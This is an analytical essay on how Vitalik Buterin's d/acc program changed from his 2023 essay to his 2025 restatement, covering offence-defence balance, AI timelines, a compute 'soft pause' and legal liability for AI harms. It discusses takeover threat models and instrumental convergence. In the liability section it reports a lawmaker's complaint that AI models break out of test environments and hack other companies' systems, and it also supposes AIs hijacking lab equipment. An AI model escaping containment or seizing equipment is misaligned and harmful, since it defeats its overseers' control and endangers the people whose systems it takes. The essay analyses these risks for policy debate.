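# How the d/acc program changed between its 2023 statement and its 2025 restatement

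## What the 2023 statement said and what it left open

d/acc is a program for steering technology. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, and to do so without concentrating power. The "d" stands for several words at once (defensive, decentralized, democratic, differential) and "acc" is short for acceleration. Vitalik Buterin introduced the name in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of 27 November 2023 (the 2023 statement). He revised the program in *d/acc: one year later* (2025), which he published on 5 January 2025 (the 2025 restatement).

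Buterin is a programmer and a cofounder of Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central owner. He created it at 19, according to Fortune (2023), and by 2023 his essays on technology and politics also had a wide readership. He had already funded some of the work he recommends. In 2021 he gave away a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. He told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, that he had expected the coins to fetch at most $25 million and that the recipients got about $470 million for them. Part of that went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease.

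The 2023 statement was a reply to the "techno-optimist manifesto", a defence of technology and of markets as the way to build it, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published in October 2023. Fortune (2023) picked out the manifesto's claims that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and innovation spirals upward without end, and that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, with letting people die whom AI could have saved being a form of murder. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gathering followers around similar ideas. Ten days before Buterin's essay appeared, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tried to fire its chief executive and failed, which set off a public argument about whether AI was moving too fast.

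### Direction as well as speed

Buterin began by siding with Andreessen. He showed a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which the overall rise is far larger than any of the dips from the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward. He argued that if technology does this much good, delaying it by even ten years does great harm. He was also wary of slowing individual sectors, since each depends on the others.

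Buterin disagreed with Andreessen about where the gains from technology come from. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. New versions of a technology often fix problems caused by earlier ones, but in these cases people had to set out to fix them. His central claim was therefore that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that maximizing profit will not lead to the right direction by itself.

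A cartoon in the essay, which Buterin discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview, shows a boy on a road with a bear behind him and a fork ahead. The bear will catch him if he stops, but if he runs without looking, he may take the branch that leads to a dark castle.

The environmental cases are a limited guide to the future because in each one people could see the damage, survive it and repair it afterwards. If a technology's first serious failure kills everyone, nobody is left to fix it, which is roughly why Buterin treated AI separately.

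### The offence-defence balance

To tell good technologies from bad ones, Buterin used the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to protect something compared with how hard it is to attack it. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had for years discussed "differential technology development", which means building protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Buterin called d/acc a re-branding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

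The added weight rests on the political claim that free government does better where defence is easy. His main example was Switzerland, which gives its cantons great power, decides major questions by referendum, and has survived partly because mountains surround it. He also cited Zomia, the uplands of Southeast Asia whose stateless peoples the anthropologist James C. Scott described. He contrasted these with the Eurasian steppe, which is flat and open to attack on horseback.

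When attack is easy, somebody has to go after the attackers, and groups are bad at doing that democratically. Buterin had seen a small example at Gitcoin Grants, where many small donors steer a shared pot of money towards projects they like. Some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom other users disliked, so he proposed letting people pay to take money away from a project. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups handle harms much worse than benefits, and that this is why even quite democratic organisations leave punishment to a central board. Good defences reduce the number of decisions about whom to punish. If software is secure, governments don't need to chase each hacker across borders, and if vaccines come fast, nobody has to hunt down superspreaders.

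A few chosen places cannot establish the political rule, and Buterin gave a counterexample elsewhere in the essay. He noted that local strongmen can steal and oppress where the emperor is far away. Difficult terrain protects whoever already holds it, whether a canton or a warlord.

The 2023 statement also left open how to decide which technologies count as defensive. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, written two days after the essay came out, expected this to be very tricky because most technologies have both offensive and defensive uses. Many nuclear states describe their weapons as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine an offensive technology. Buterin had granted that the category has blurred edges, but answered that "freedom" does too and people still find the word useful. That answer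 is fair for air filters but helps much less with AI, which can write an attack as readily as a software patch.

He sorted defensive technology into four domains, two in the world of atoms and two in the world of bits:

- Macro physical defence covers large things, and he thought its most underrated part was resilient infrastructure, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains.
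- Micro physical defence, or biodefence, covers air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that local facilities can make.
- Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people readily agree who the attacker is, such as a break-in to someone's digital wallet, and it includes Buterin's own field of blockchains and cryptography.
- Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, such as misinformation, and his favourite tool was Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) that shows a correction when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

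Buterin admitted that he had shoehorned some tools into the category of defense. Tools such as pol.is, which finds points of agreement between hostile groups, help well-meaning people reach consensus but don't protect them against a specific attacker.

### What the essay said about AI

Buterin treated AI separately because he saw it as a new type of mind that might overtake people, unlike inventions such as the printing press or the telephone. He gave several reasons to fear it.

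The first danger Buterin described was extinction. He relied on an argument called instrumental convergence: a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) will serve its goal better, whatever that goal is, if it gathers resources and keeps itself safe. The Earth is full of resources, and people are a threat to the AI's safety. Nobody knows how to give such a system a goal of protecting people that will hold up in situations its makers did not foresee. Buterin cited a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers on average put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%. He called the whole argument speculative but thought it had survived more than a decade of scrutiny and deserved some worry.

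Buterin also wanted more than human survival. In the science fiction most often recommended to him as a good future, Iain Banks's Culture novels, benevolent machines run everything and people are in effect their pets. He did not expect people to stay in charge by giving orders. He asked readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old and to consider whether they could talk the child into signing their release. Nielsen thought this argument was plausible but too quick. He pointed out that people still run the world chess championship, even though chess is fiercely competitive and computers play it far better than people do. The example shows that superior ability in one field does not bring control, but it has less force against a system that is also better at persuasion and planning.

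The other danger was that a few people could gain extreme power. Even the worst empires of the past could monitor only so much, so opponents always had somewhere to regroup. AI removes that limit. Buterin observed that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and feared that the same management technology would let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, keep a country under its control. Robot armies would remove another check on power, because human soldiers can refuse orders.

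These two fears suggest opposite remedies, and Buterin was unhappy with both. Some people worried about extinction want a single international consortium to build advanced AI. He doubted that anyone would trust it, and offered polls as evidence. On three platforms he asked whether people would rather see one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years, and he varied the monopolist between a corporation, a government and a multinational body. Delay won a majority in all nine polls and won by at least two to one in seven. Nielsen pointed out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder tend to dislike central control to begin with. Repeating the poll does not remove this selection effect. The question also offered only two answers, so people may have chosen delay mostly to reject the monopolist.

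The rival remedy is to have many AIs controlled by many different people, so that none dominates. Buterin knew from Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. The share of the network running Prysm, the most popular software, had fallen from above 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. The balance may not hold at all among AIs that improve themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explained that the ratios between AIs stay fixed if they all grow exponentially, but the leader's advantage widens if growth is faster than that.

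For example, suppose one AI starts with capability 1.1 and another with 1.0. If each grows at a rate proportional to its capability (dx/dt = x), the ratio between them stays at 1.1. If the rate is instead proportional to the square of capability (dx/dt = x²), so that better AIs are also better at improving themselves, each follows x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is its starting capability. The ratio then rises to 1.22 at t = 0.5, 1.83 at t = 0.8, and 11 at t = 0.9. Whether real AI progress resembles the second equation is an open empirical question, but if it does, a 10% lead would not stay small.

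Buterin instead proposed merging people with AI. This would start with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as an AI version of Photoshop in which artist and machine revise a picture together. Brain-computer interfaces would come next and cut the delay between thought and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers. He wanted an open-source movement to lead this work because the interfaces would read and write to people's minds. He thought merging might also be safer, because human feedback at every step leaves less planning to the machine. It also gave developers something to build, whereas the safety movement mostly told them to stop.

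Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, called merging humans with AI a false hope. He argued that dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and that brain interfaces would take longer. Even with enough time, he said, the most capable system would not be built around a human, just as someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build the plane around a bird. Buterin replied that intelligence differs from flight because much of it consists of handling other people, which evolution has fitted humans for, and because developers already train AI on vast amounts of human writing. He conceded that this might not hold up under long competition. His own case for merging starts from competition, since he had written that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless there is a world government. The concession matters because whoever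 builds it could also leave the human out.

### A program without brakes

The essay contains very little on how to slow dangerous AI, which is surprising because Buterin had just reported nine polls in favour of delay. He came nearest when he asked whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for biomedical uses, might prove more popular than licensing schemes if governments also required open source for the models they still allowed, but he did not develop the idea. Elsewhere he told libertarian readers that d/acc could accept some government intervention if cultural pressure failed, but he did not name any. The rest was advice to builders about what to build, which companies could ignore without consequence.

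In the 2025 restatement, Buterin conceded that the 2023 essay had named no specific way to hold back dangerous AI, and that its appeals not to build the riskier kinds of superintelligence had been "vague".

Nielsen had noticed a second gap within two days. If the pursuit of profit will not lead in the right direction, markets have to change, and Buterin never specified how. Safety and security are partly public goods, so markets supply too little of them because many people benefit without paying. Nielsen had in mind changes like a price on carbon. He also cited the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created, and thought the world would be better off in the long run if those companies had made ten times the profit. He thought an appeal to developers' values might not be compelling enough to make up the difference.

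A day later, Nielsen added his largest worry, about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could wreck civilization and would be easy to make once anyone knew how. He thought d/acc was very sensible if no such recipes exist. If some do, the only protection may be never to learn them, and a program of building defences cannot ensure that. A later version of d/acc could repair the market problem, but recipes for ruin may limit the whole approach.

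The essay was generally well received, including by people who otherwise opposed each other. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of AI doom had ever shared with approval. He also put a cynical explanation to Buterin, that everyone liked the essay because it took no side on whether to slow AI down. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that he could do more by influencing what people choose to build. In one sign of such influence, the startup incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program, inspired by the essay, for defensive companies, with an option to invest $250,000 in each. But Buterin also said that, in his experience with Ethereum, people change perhaps 10% of what they do after he recommends something, and the other 90% is a new description of what they were already doing.

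### The year between the texts

The July 2024 80,000 Hours interview with Vitalik Buterin shows his thinking about regulation halfway between the essays. He put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9%, down from about 10% the year before, partly because progress had felt slower to him. He said the two main criticisms of d/acc were that nobody had said who would pay for it and that it made little sense if powerful AI was five years away. His own estimates of when powerful AI would arrive ranged from five years to 500, so he thought slow defences were still worth working on.

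Buterin was wary of pausing AI. He argued that an AI just short of the dangerous kind would be worth trillions of dollars to a company and might give a country world domination, so stopping everyone from building one would take something close to a global government. Once that existed, he expected factions to fight to use it for other ends. For example, they might ban genetic enhancement of human intelligence, a technology he favours. Nuclear weapons had been easier to restrict because states could limit intrusive controls to one recognisable kind of object, and he could find no equally clear line for AI.

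Buterin supported only modest measures. He thought AI rules should exempt any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware. The benefits people want from open models, such as privacy and a service that nobody can withdraw, come only with models small enough to run at home, so the exemption would protect most of what they care about. He also liked the British government's approach at the time, which was to build up the expertise to test models and hold off on most regulation until a critical moment. He said acting too early would look like crying wolf. The plan depends on somebody recognising that moment, and he admitted that there might be no clear warning.

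On 14 November 2024, Devcon (2024), the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day summit devoted to d/acc in Bangkok. Buterin (2024) opened it with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision*. The day's themes included biodefence, "public epistemics" and physical resilience. Devcon's *Neurotech* (2024) session covered brain technology, and *Open + Decentralized AI* had a short slot. Buterin joined the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

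Buterin came away pleased that people from distant fields had taken a real interest in each other's work, and wrote that this alone showed the value of the idea. It shows that the idea can fill a room with people who would not otherwise meet. Whether they can build the defences in time was the objection he found most compelling, and seven weeks later he tried to answer it in the 2025 restatement. Its main changes are these:

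| Subject | 2023 statement | 2025 restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | No stated horizon | Plans for superintelligence in as little as five years |
| Regulation | General appeal to avoid risky AI | Legal liability as the first choice |
| Emergency measure | None | Ability to cut the world's computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years |
| Who controls the brake | Distrust of every candidate | Several international bodies, which must all agree |
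| Purpose of defences | A safer and freer world in general | Also to block the routes by which AI could take over |
| Role of crypto | Mainly a set of defensive tools | Also a community of early users and a source of funding methods |
| Paying for defences | Market changes left unspecified | New ways to fund public goods |
| Positive vision | Merging with AI, loosely attached to the rest | A "survive vs thrive" axis across all the domains |

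## The objection from short AI timelines

Buterin thought the most compelling objection to his 2023 statement came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that d/acc makes sense if strong AI is half a century away, since that leaves time to build the good things he describes. But they expected AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work) in about three years and superintelligence another three years later. On that timetable, the defences will not be ready, so governments must also slow the dangerous work with strong rules that may upset powerful people.

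Part of the 2025 restatement is open to the same objection. Early in the essay, Buterin imagines a pandemic scare in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility can make are due within weeks. The disease is gone two months later. The AI in this scene is a personal assistant that runs on its owner's device and recommends restaurants with clean air. If the critics' timetable is right, superintelligence arrives around 2031, eleven years before the scare, and whether people could still live as the scene describes would depend on how that turned out.

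### The readiness gap

The disagreement is about the readiness gap, which is the number of years a defence still needs minus the number of years until the AI it must withstand arrives. The defence is late if the gap is positive and early if it is negative. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Invented case | Years the defences need | Years until the AI arrives | Readiness gap |
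|---|---|---|---|
| AI is far off | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| AI is close | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| AI is close, but a pause adds two years | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| AI is close, but defence work goes twice as fast | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The defences are the same in the first two rows. Two people can therefore agree about vaccines and secure software but still disagree about whether d/acc is enough, because one expects AI in fifty years and the other in five.

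The 2023 statement addressed only the first number, by urging people to build defences faster. In the second row, that means doing ten years' work in five. In 2025, Buterin gave some reasons to think the work was speeding up. AI can help build other technologies, and he found writing any kind of software significantly easier than it had been two years before. But AI progress also shortens the time until dangerous AI arrives. Which effect is larger probably varies by defence. An AI that writes code can repair code almost at once, but it can't install air filters in a million buildings, which takes money and workers.

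It also matters which AI the defence has to withstand. On the critics' timetable, a ten-year program would finish seven years after AGI and four years after superintelligence. Biodefence may have to be ready by the time AGI arrives, since a person who uses AGI to design a virus doesn't need superintelligence.

The average expected arrival time of AI is a poor basis for planning if late defences could mean extinction. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in fifty. The average is 27.5 years, so a ten-year program would, on average, finish 17.5 years before AI arrives, a readiness gap of −17.5 years. But there is still a 50% chance that the defences arrive five years late.

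### Planning for the least convenient world

Near the end of the restatement, Buterin wrote that superintelligence might arrive in five years or in fifty, so he did not adopt the critics' forecast. He asked what regulation he would support in "the least convenient world", where the risk from AI is high and superintelligence may be only five years away. The phrase comes from rationalist blogs and refers to the practice of answering an opponent on the version of the facts that suits you worst, so that you can't escape the argument by disputing a detail.

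This is a sensible approach because informed people who disagree widely about AI timelines might still agree on what to do if timelines turn out to be short. Buterin illustrated the section with a chart of the timelines given by people at Zuzalu, a 2023 gathering in Montenegro, and noted in the caption how much they differed.

He proposed making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes and, if that proved too weak, creating the ability to impose a "soft pause" by cutting the world's compute for a year or two. Both proposals fit the method, because liability does little harm if AI develops slowly or proves harmless, and the ability to pause does little harm until somebody uses it. A ban on large AI models would be much harder to justify this way, because it would do its full harm even if the least convenient world never came.

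However, the method provides no way to tell when we are in that world, and somebody has to judge that before using the pause. The measures also take time to put in place. If AI is five years away and a government needs three years to pass a law and get the necessary hardware into data centres, the law protects people for only the last two. Anyone who believes the critics' timetable should therefore care about the speed of legislation almost as much as its content.

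Buterin still opposed slowing technology in general. He offered d/acc as an alternative to "domination, deceleration and doom", and argued that a slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats gets ahead. He accepted that restraint can work for a while, as it has so far with nuclear non-proliferation, but did not think it could work forever. A temporary slowdown of AI is only just consistent with that view, and its value depends heavily on what people do with the extra time.

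Nielsen had been more hopeful about restraint in his 2023 notes. He wrote that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even when hugely profitable industries depend on them. His examples included asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He credited what he called a governance feedback loop, in which a worse threat draws a stronger response. These cases are good evidence that people can stop a profitable technology, but weaker evidence that they can do it within five years, because the products were in wide use long before governments restricted them.

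### Whether the diagnosis changed

Buterin told developers to build in 2023 and asked for an emergency brake in 2025, but the two essays offer only weak support for reading this as a change of mind driven by fear.

In the 2023 statement, Buterin included a section called "Existential risk is a big deal". ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, highlighted its central comparison, that even the worst climate change, pandemic or nuclear war would leave some survivors to rebuild civilization, whereas a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave none. FXStreet (2023) quoted his warning that "Even Mars may not be safe". Buterin then set out the argument for misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

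The 2025 restatement says very little about misalignment compared with the 2023 essay. Buterin mentioned doom and irreversible human disempowerment in his opening paragraph, referred later to the classic scenario of an AI "going rogue", and listed some ways AI could take over the world. He added no new argument or evidence that misalignment is likely.

His stated odds had also fallen to 8 or 9% by the 2024 interview, whereas a conversion would be expected to raise them. He told 80,000 Hours that the scenarios where everything goes wrong within five years seemed less likely to him than they had a year earlier. About five months after the interview was published, he published a plan for exactly those scenarios. He may have changed his mind about the speed of AI in the meantime, but he didn't say so. The restatement mentions two recent models, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model Deepseek v3, but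 he used them to show that rules based on the cost of training go out of date quickly. He said he was discussing regulation because his critics had a good argument that his first essay had not answered.

So the change was mostly in the policy. Buterin introduced his proposal for a way to switch off up to 99% of the world's compute as what he would choose if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He did not call for it outright, so the proposal doesn't clearly show that he had become more worried.

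Buterin's view of the danger from militaries did change. In 2023 he worried that robots would carry out a dictator's orders where human soldiers might refuse. In 2025 he named militaries as the actors most likely to be responsible if superintelligence ends in doom. He pointed to the past half-century of biosecurity, in which militaries were willing to do frightening things and easily made mistakes, and to the rapid spread of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. This connects two fears that the first essay had mostly kept separate, because an army racing for an advantage could build a system that escapes everyone's control, including its own. Military involvement also makes regulation harder, because governments tend to exempt their armed forces from safety rules.

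### Suits for the mind

Buterin's preferred kind of AI stayed much the same, but he described it more precisely in 2025. He wanted developers to build "mecha suits for the human mind" and to avoid creating "self-sustaining intelligent life". A mecha is a giant robot from Japanese comics and cartoons with a human pilot inside. Such an AI keeps responding to what its user wants, so Buterin argued that it would not do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to. A self-sustaining AI is the kind most likely to act on its own. He thought that making users liable for harm would push the market towards mecha suits, because customers would pay for products that reduced their risk of being sued.

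He also restated his path towards merging people with AI. He said developers should avoid highly autonomous agents for now. Besides brain-computer interfaces, he listed virtual reality and myoelectrics (devices that read the electrical signals in muscles, for example at the wrist) as ways to tighten the feedback between person and machine.

The argument for suits is good when the pilot can follow what the suit is doing. A person who approves every step of a plan they can't evaluate has only nominal control. Buterin raised a version of this problem in 2023, when he wrote that no group of people using tools with their hands could hold its own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster, so he wanted direct links to the brain. By his own account, the suit works against superintelligence only once it has a brain interface, and Wiblin had already objected that dangerous AI would probably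 arrive first. Merging with AI may be the part of d/acc that is furthest from being ready, and it helps least if AI timelines are only five years.

Nielsen worried instead about who makes the mecha suits. He argued that technology gives control to the people who build the tools, even when the tools are open source. In principle anyone may rewrite their web browser, but almost everyone uses the one they are given. A superintelligent assistant could rewrite it on request, but he expected this to return only some control to ordinary people, and not much, because saying precisely what you want is itself a skill. If he is right, mecha suits could keep humans in charge while leaving most people with little say.

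The restatement has no program of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The word "alignment" comes up in a remark about the values that crypto users share with d/acc. In 2023 Buterin did mention the research, if only to observe that it lacked economic incentives. That makes its absence in 2025 odd, because the new essay has a long section on how to pay for valuable work that has no natural business model, and alignment research seems an obvious candidate.

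The omission follows from one of his principles. He wanted technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". A well-sealed computer or a building with clean air protects people whatever the attacker's goals are, and nobody has to look inside an AI to check that the protection works. This is an advantage because an AI's goals are hard to verify. The drawback is that safety then depends entirely on the defences holding against an AI far cleverer than the people who built them. Alignment research may not be finished in time either, but if it succeeds, there is one fewer attacker to defend against.

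### How worried Buterin is, and compared with whom

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that AI progress had felt slower to him, and that he thought the leap in ability between March 2022 and March 2023 was larger than the one in the following year. He gave two possible explanations. The first was that developers had learned that training a model was worth a billion dollars rather than a hundred, which they could learn only once. This surprised Wiblin, since people thought GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million, far below the most a large technology company could spend. The second explanation was that engineers had begun to take the risks seriously and were holding back a little, though Buterin said he was not convinced of this.

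Neither is a strong reason to expect a long wait. Companies can find new ways to make models more capable by spending money, and Buterin described one in 2025 when he remarked that costs were moving from training models to running them. If caution slowed progress, competition could remove that caution.

Wiblin, whose own estimate was around 10%, called this almost the most inconvenient figure a person could hold. He said that the benefits of faster AI clearly outweigh a risk of one in a thousand, that the present course is obviously crazy if the risk is one in two, and that it is really unclear what to do between 1 and 10%. Buterin compared this middle range to Covid, which he thought was so hard politically because it was only medium-bad medically. A disease that killed 45% of those who caught it would have united everyone behind drastic measures, and one no worse than flu would have needed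 none.

In August 2025 Buterin debated Liron Shapira, a technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. Shapira puts the chance of doom at 50%, according to the title of a 2026 interview with Team Futurism. At a conference in June 2026, Shapira (2026) divided the case for extinction into separate claims and invited the audience to challenge them one at a time. The claims are that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first superintelligences, and that even a world with aligned superintelligence would settle into a lethal equilibrium.

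D/acc has the most to offer on the last claim, because a lethal equilibrium arises when attack is much easier than defence, and the program's whole aim is to change that balance. Buterin responded to the claim about timing by planning for the possibility that it is true. He has the least to say in response to the claim about alignment. If the first superintelligence is misaligned and strong enough to win quickly, the world never reaches an equilibrium, and better defences would have to defeat it on their first real test.

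Buterin's later public appearances addressed the same two fears. In 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, a leading voice of e/acc who writes as Beff Jezos. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarized d/acc as more careful acceleration, meant to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. In May, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) covered the risks of relying on AI too much and "sanctuary technology", systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom to act. This discussion is closer to his old concern that people would end up as pets than to a concern about short timelines.

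### What other forecasters expected

The most dramatic well-known short forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. Buterin replied that July, and Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's writers, reposted the reply with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another of the writers, has since put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 25% in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, where he defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

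Alexander then estimates how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence, which he defines as an AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year if it controlled resources like labs and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this takes under two years, 50% under ten and 75% under fifty. Buterin's critics had allowed three years for this step, the second half of their timetable. Alexander's estimates imply that three years is probably too short, even though he helped write *AI 2027*.

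The objection still stands, because it doesn't depend on the short timetable being the most likely one. In the least convenient world Buterin described in January 2025, superintelligence arrives by about the start of 2030. One way this could happen is for AGI to arrive by the end of 2027, which has a 25% chance on Alexander's figures, and for superintelligence to follow within two years, which also has a 25% chance. If the two events are independent, the chance of both is about 6%. The chance of superintelligence by 2030 on Alexander's assumptions is likely higher, because the events probably aren't independent (whatever makes AGI come early would likely speed up the next step too) and because there are other ways to reach the same date, such as AGI in 2028 and superintelligence a year later.

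Alexander's figures also imply a 25% chance that superintelligence arrives fifty years or more after AGI. A defence that needs ten years from 2026 would be ready in 2036, which is at least four decades early in that case but six years late if superintelligence comes at the start of 2030.

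## Legal liability as the first choice of regulation

For a world with short timelines, Buterin preferred to regulate AI through legal liability, which would let people sue you if your AI injures them. He warned that AI rules tend to fit only the technology of the day and to exempt the military. Liability copes well with changing technology but, as he admitted, does poorly at covering the military.

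### Thresholds and exemptions

California's SB 1047, the main AI bill of 2024, would have made developers test their models for safety before release and held them liable if they took too little care. It applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to fine-tune, which means training an existing model further. Buterin disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open source, because the thresholds were so high that even Meta's open-weight Llama 3 probably fell below them.

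He objected instead that the bill was overfitted, a statistical term for a model that fits past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. DeepSeek had trained V3 for only about $6 million, and o1 shifted spending from training to use because it reasons at length before answering. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years, and the law would no longer cover it, though it would be just as dangerous.

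DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 leaves out earlier research and experiments. But SB 1047's threshold was also based only on the computing cost of training, so V3 would have fallen well below it.

The military problem is harder to fix by better drafting. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes. Lawsuits have the same gap, because people can sue the US government only if it consents, and it does not consent to claims arising from wartime combat. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court extended some of this protection to contractors that build equipment to government-approved specifications. So liability has the least effect on the organisations Buterin considers most likely to cause a disaster. It may still help a little where a company sells much the same model to civilians and to the army, since some of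 the care it takes for civilian customers will carry over to the military version.

### Four parties to sue

Buterin would place liability on users first. The link between how a developer builds a model and what people later do with it is often unclear, but the user decides exactly how to use it. Making users liable gives them a reason to use AI carefully and to choose products that follow their instructions. Buterin worried that companies held liable for their customers' actions might keep their models secret, demand identity documents, monitor what people type or refuse to serve whole regions of the world. User liability avoids these side effects. It also treats open-weight and closed models alike, because it does not matter where the user got the model. However, users who are anonymous or too poor to pay would escape it.

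The argument for starting with users is weaker when the AI is an agent that works alone for hours and takes many steps its user never sees. Sometimes there is no outside user. When three members of Congress published an outline for an AI safety bill in November 2026, one of them complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). In a case like that, the developer is also the user, and the victim may never have bought an AI product.

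The next party is the deployer, a business that offers an AI model to users, whether or not it built the model. A deployer can screen requests, cut off dangerous customers and choose which models to offer, and liability gives it a reason to do so. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids this check. Buterin thought there was a high chance that the most powerful models would be closed. He wrote that if they turned out to be open, deployer liability would not be very useful but would not do much harm either. That is a good answer to people who fear the rule would destroy open models, but it doesn't resolve the concern that people could use open models to get around the rule.

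Liability gives developers a reason to test their models, train them more safely and hold them back when the tests go badly. Buterin takes much the same view of liability for developers of open-weight models, except that someone who wants a downloaded model to do something its developer disallowed usually has to fine-tune it first, a step he called a "speed-bump".

A developer's liability depends on how the law treats that fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, has written a model bill for US states that would treat frontier models (the most capable ones) as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has "substantially altered" the model. If a cheap fine-tune that removes the safeguards counts as a substantial alteration, the developer would not be responsible for foreseeable misuse. Otherwise, a developer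 that publishes a model's weights would be responsible for what strangers do with them, perhaps for years.

Buterin's most original suggestion was to make the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory would have to pay if an AI hijacked its DNA synthesiser, and so would a company if the AI used its servers. These owners are often easier to find than the person who started the AI, and are more likely to have the money to pay. The rule also works even if nobody knows which model carried out the attack, so open-weight models are no obstacle. It fits d/acc better than the other parts of the scheme because it gives owners and operators across the economy a reason to secure their equipment.

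Holding owners liable for hacked equipment also looks like the most unfair part of the proposal, because the owner is a victim of the hack. Making victims pay gives them a reason to hide break-ins that other people need to hear about quickly. Liability also improves security only if effective precautions exist. If an AI could break into a small clinic's computers whatever the clinic did, the threat of a lawsuit would not make the computers safer, though it might persuade the clinic to disconnect them. A sensible version would probably hold owners liable only if they had neglected known protections such as security updates.

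### A tax on control

Buterin applied one general principle to both deployers and developers, which he called putting a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but if they do control what they build, in his words, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes". The 20% is illustrative, and he gave no way to measure it.

A court can reasonably order a messaging company to search its users' messages for evidence of a crime if the company can read them, but a company whose encryption prevents this has nothing to hand over. In the same way, the law would require a business that runs a model on its own servers to refuse requests to design a virus, because it is able to. Someone who has published a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone's requests, so they would have less legal responsibility.

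The idea grew out of an argument Buterin made to software developers in 2019. National Magazine's *Liability with no control*, an article for Canadian lawyers, quotes his claim that control over users' data and digital possessions was quickly turning from an asset into a liability. New privacy and cryptocurrency rules were making that control expensive, which gave developers a reason to build systems that left it with users. The article warned that the law would need new guideposts if people used decentralized systems to limit their liability.

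Tying liability to control gives developers a reason to give up control. For a wallet or a chat program, this is what Buterin wants. For a model that can help design a pandemic, it is dangerous, because a developer can avoid liability by publishing the weights, and nobody can undo that. Publication is less likely if, as Buterin expects, the most powerful models stay closed because secrecy is commercially valuable, but the liability rule would weaken the incentive to keep them closed. The principle would be safer with an exception for models so dangerous that giving up control of them is itself careless.

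### The user who cannot pay

A well-known weakness of making only users liable, which Buterin raised himself, is that a user may have far less money than the harm costs. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. The invented numbers below show how this problem changes the incentive to take care.

Suppose a use of AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and a safeguard costing $20,000 a year would reduce that chance to 1 in 10,000. The safeguard would cut the expected harm by $90,000 a year, from $100,000 to $10,000, so it is well worth buying. Whether anyone buys it depends on who would have to pay for the harm and how much money they have.

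| Who is liable | Most they can pay | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | Saving | Buy it for $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | $200,000 | $200 | $20 | $180 | No |
| Small deployer | $10 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 | No |
| Large developer | $10 billion | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | Yes |

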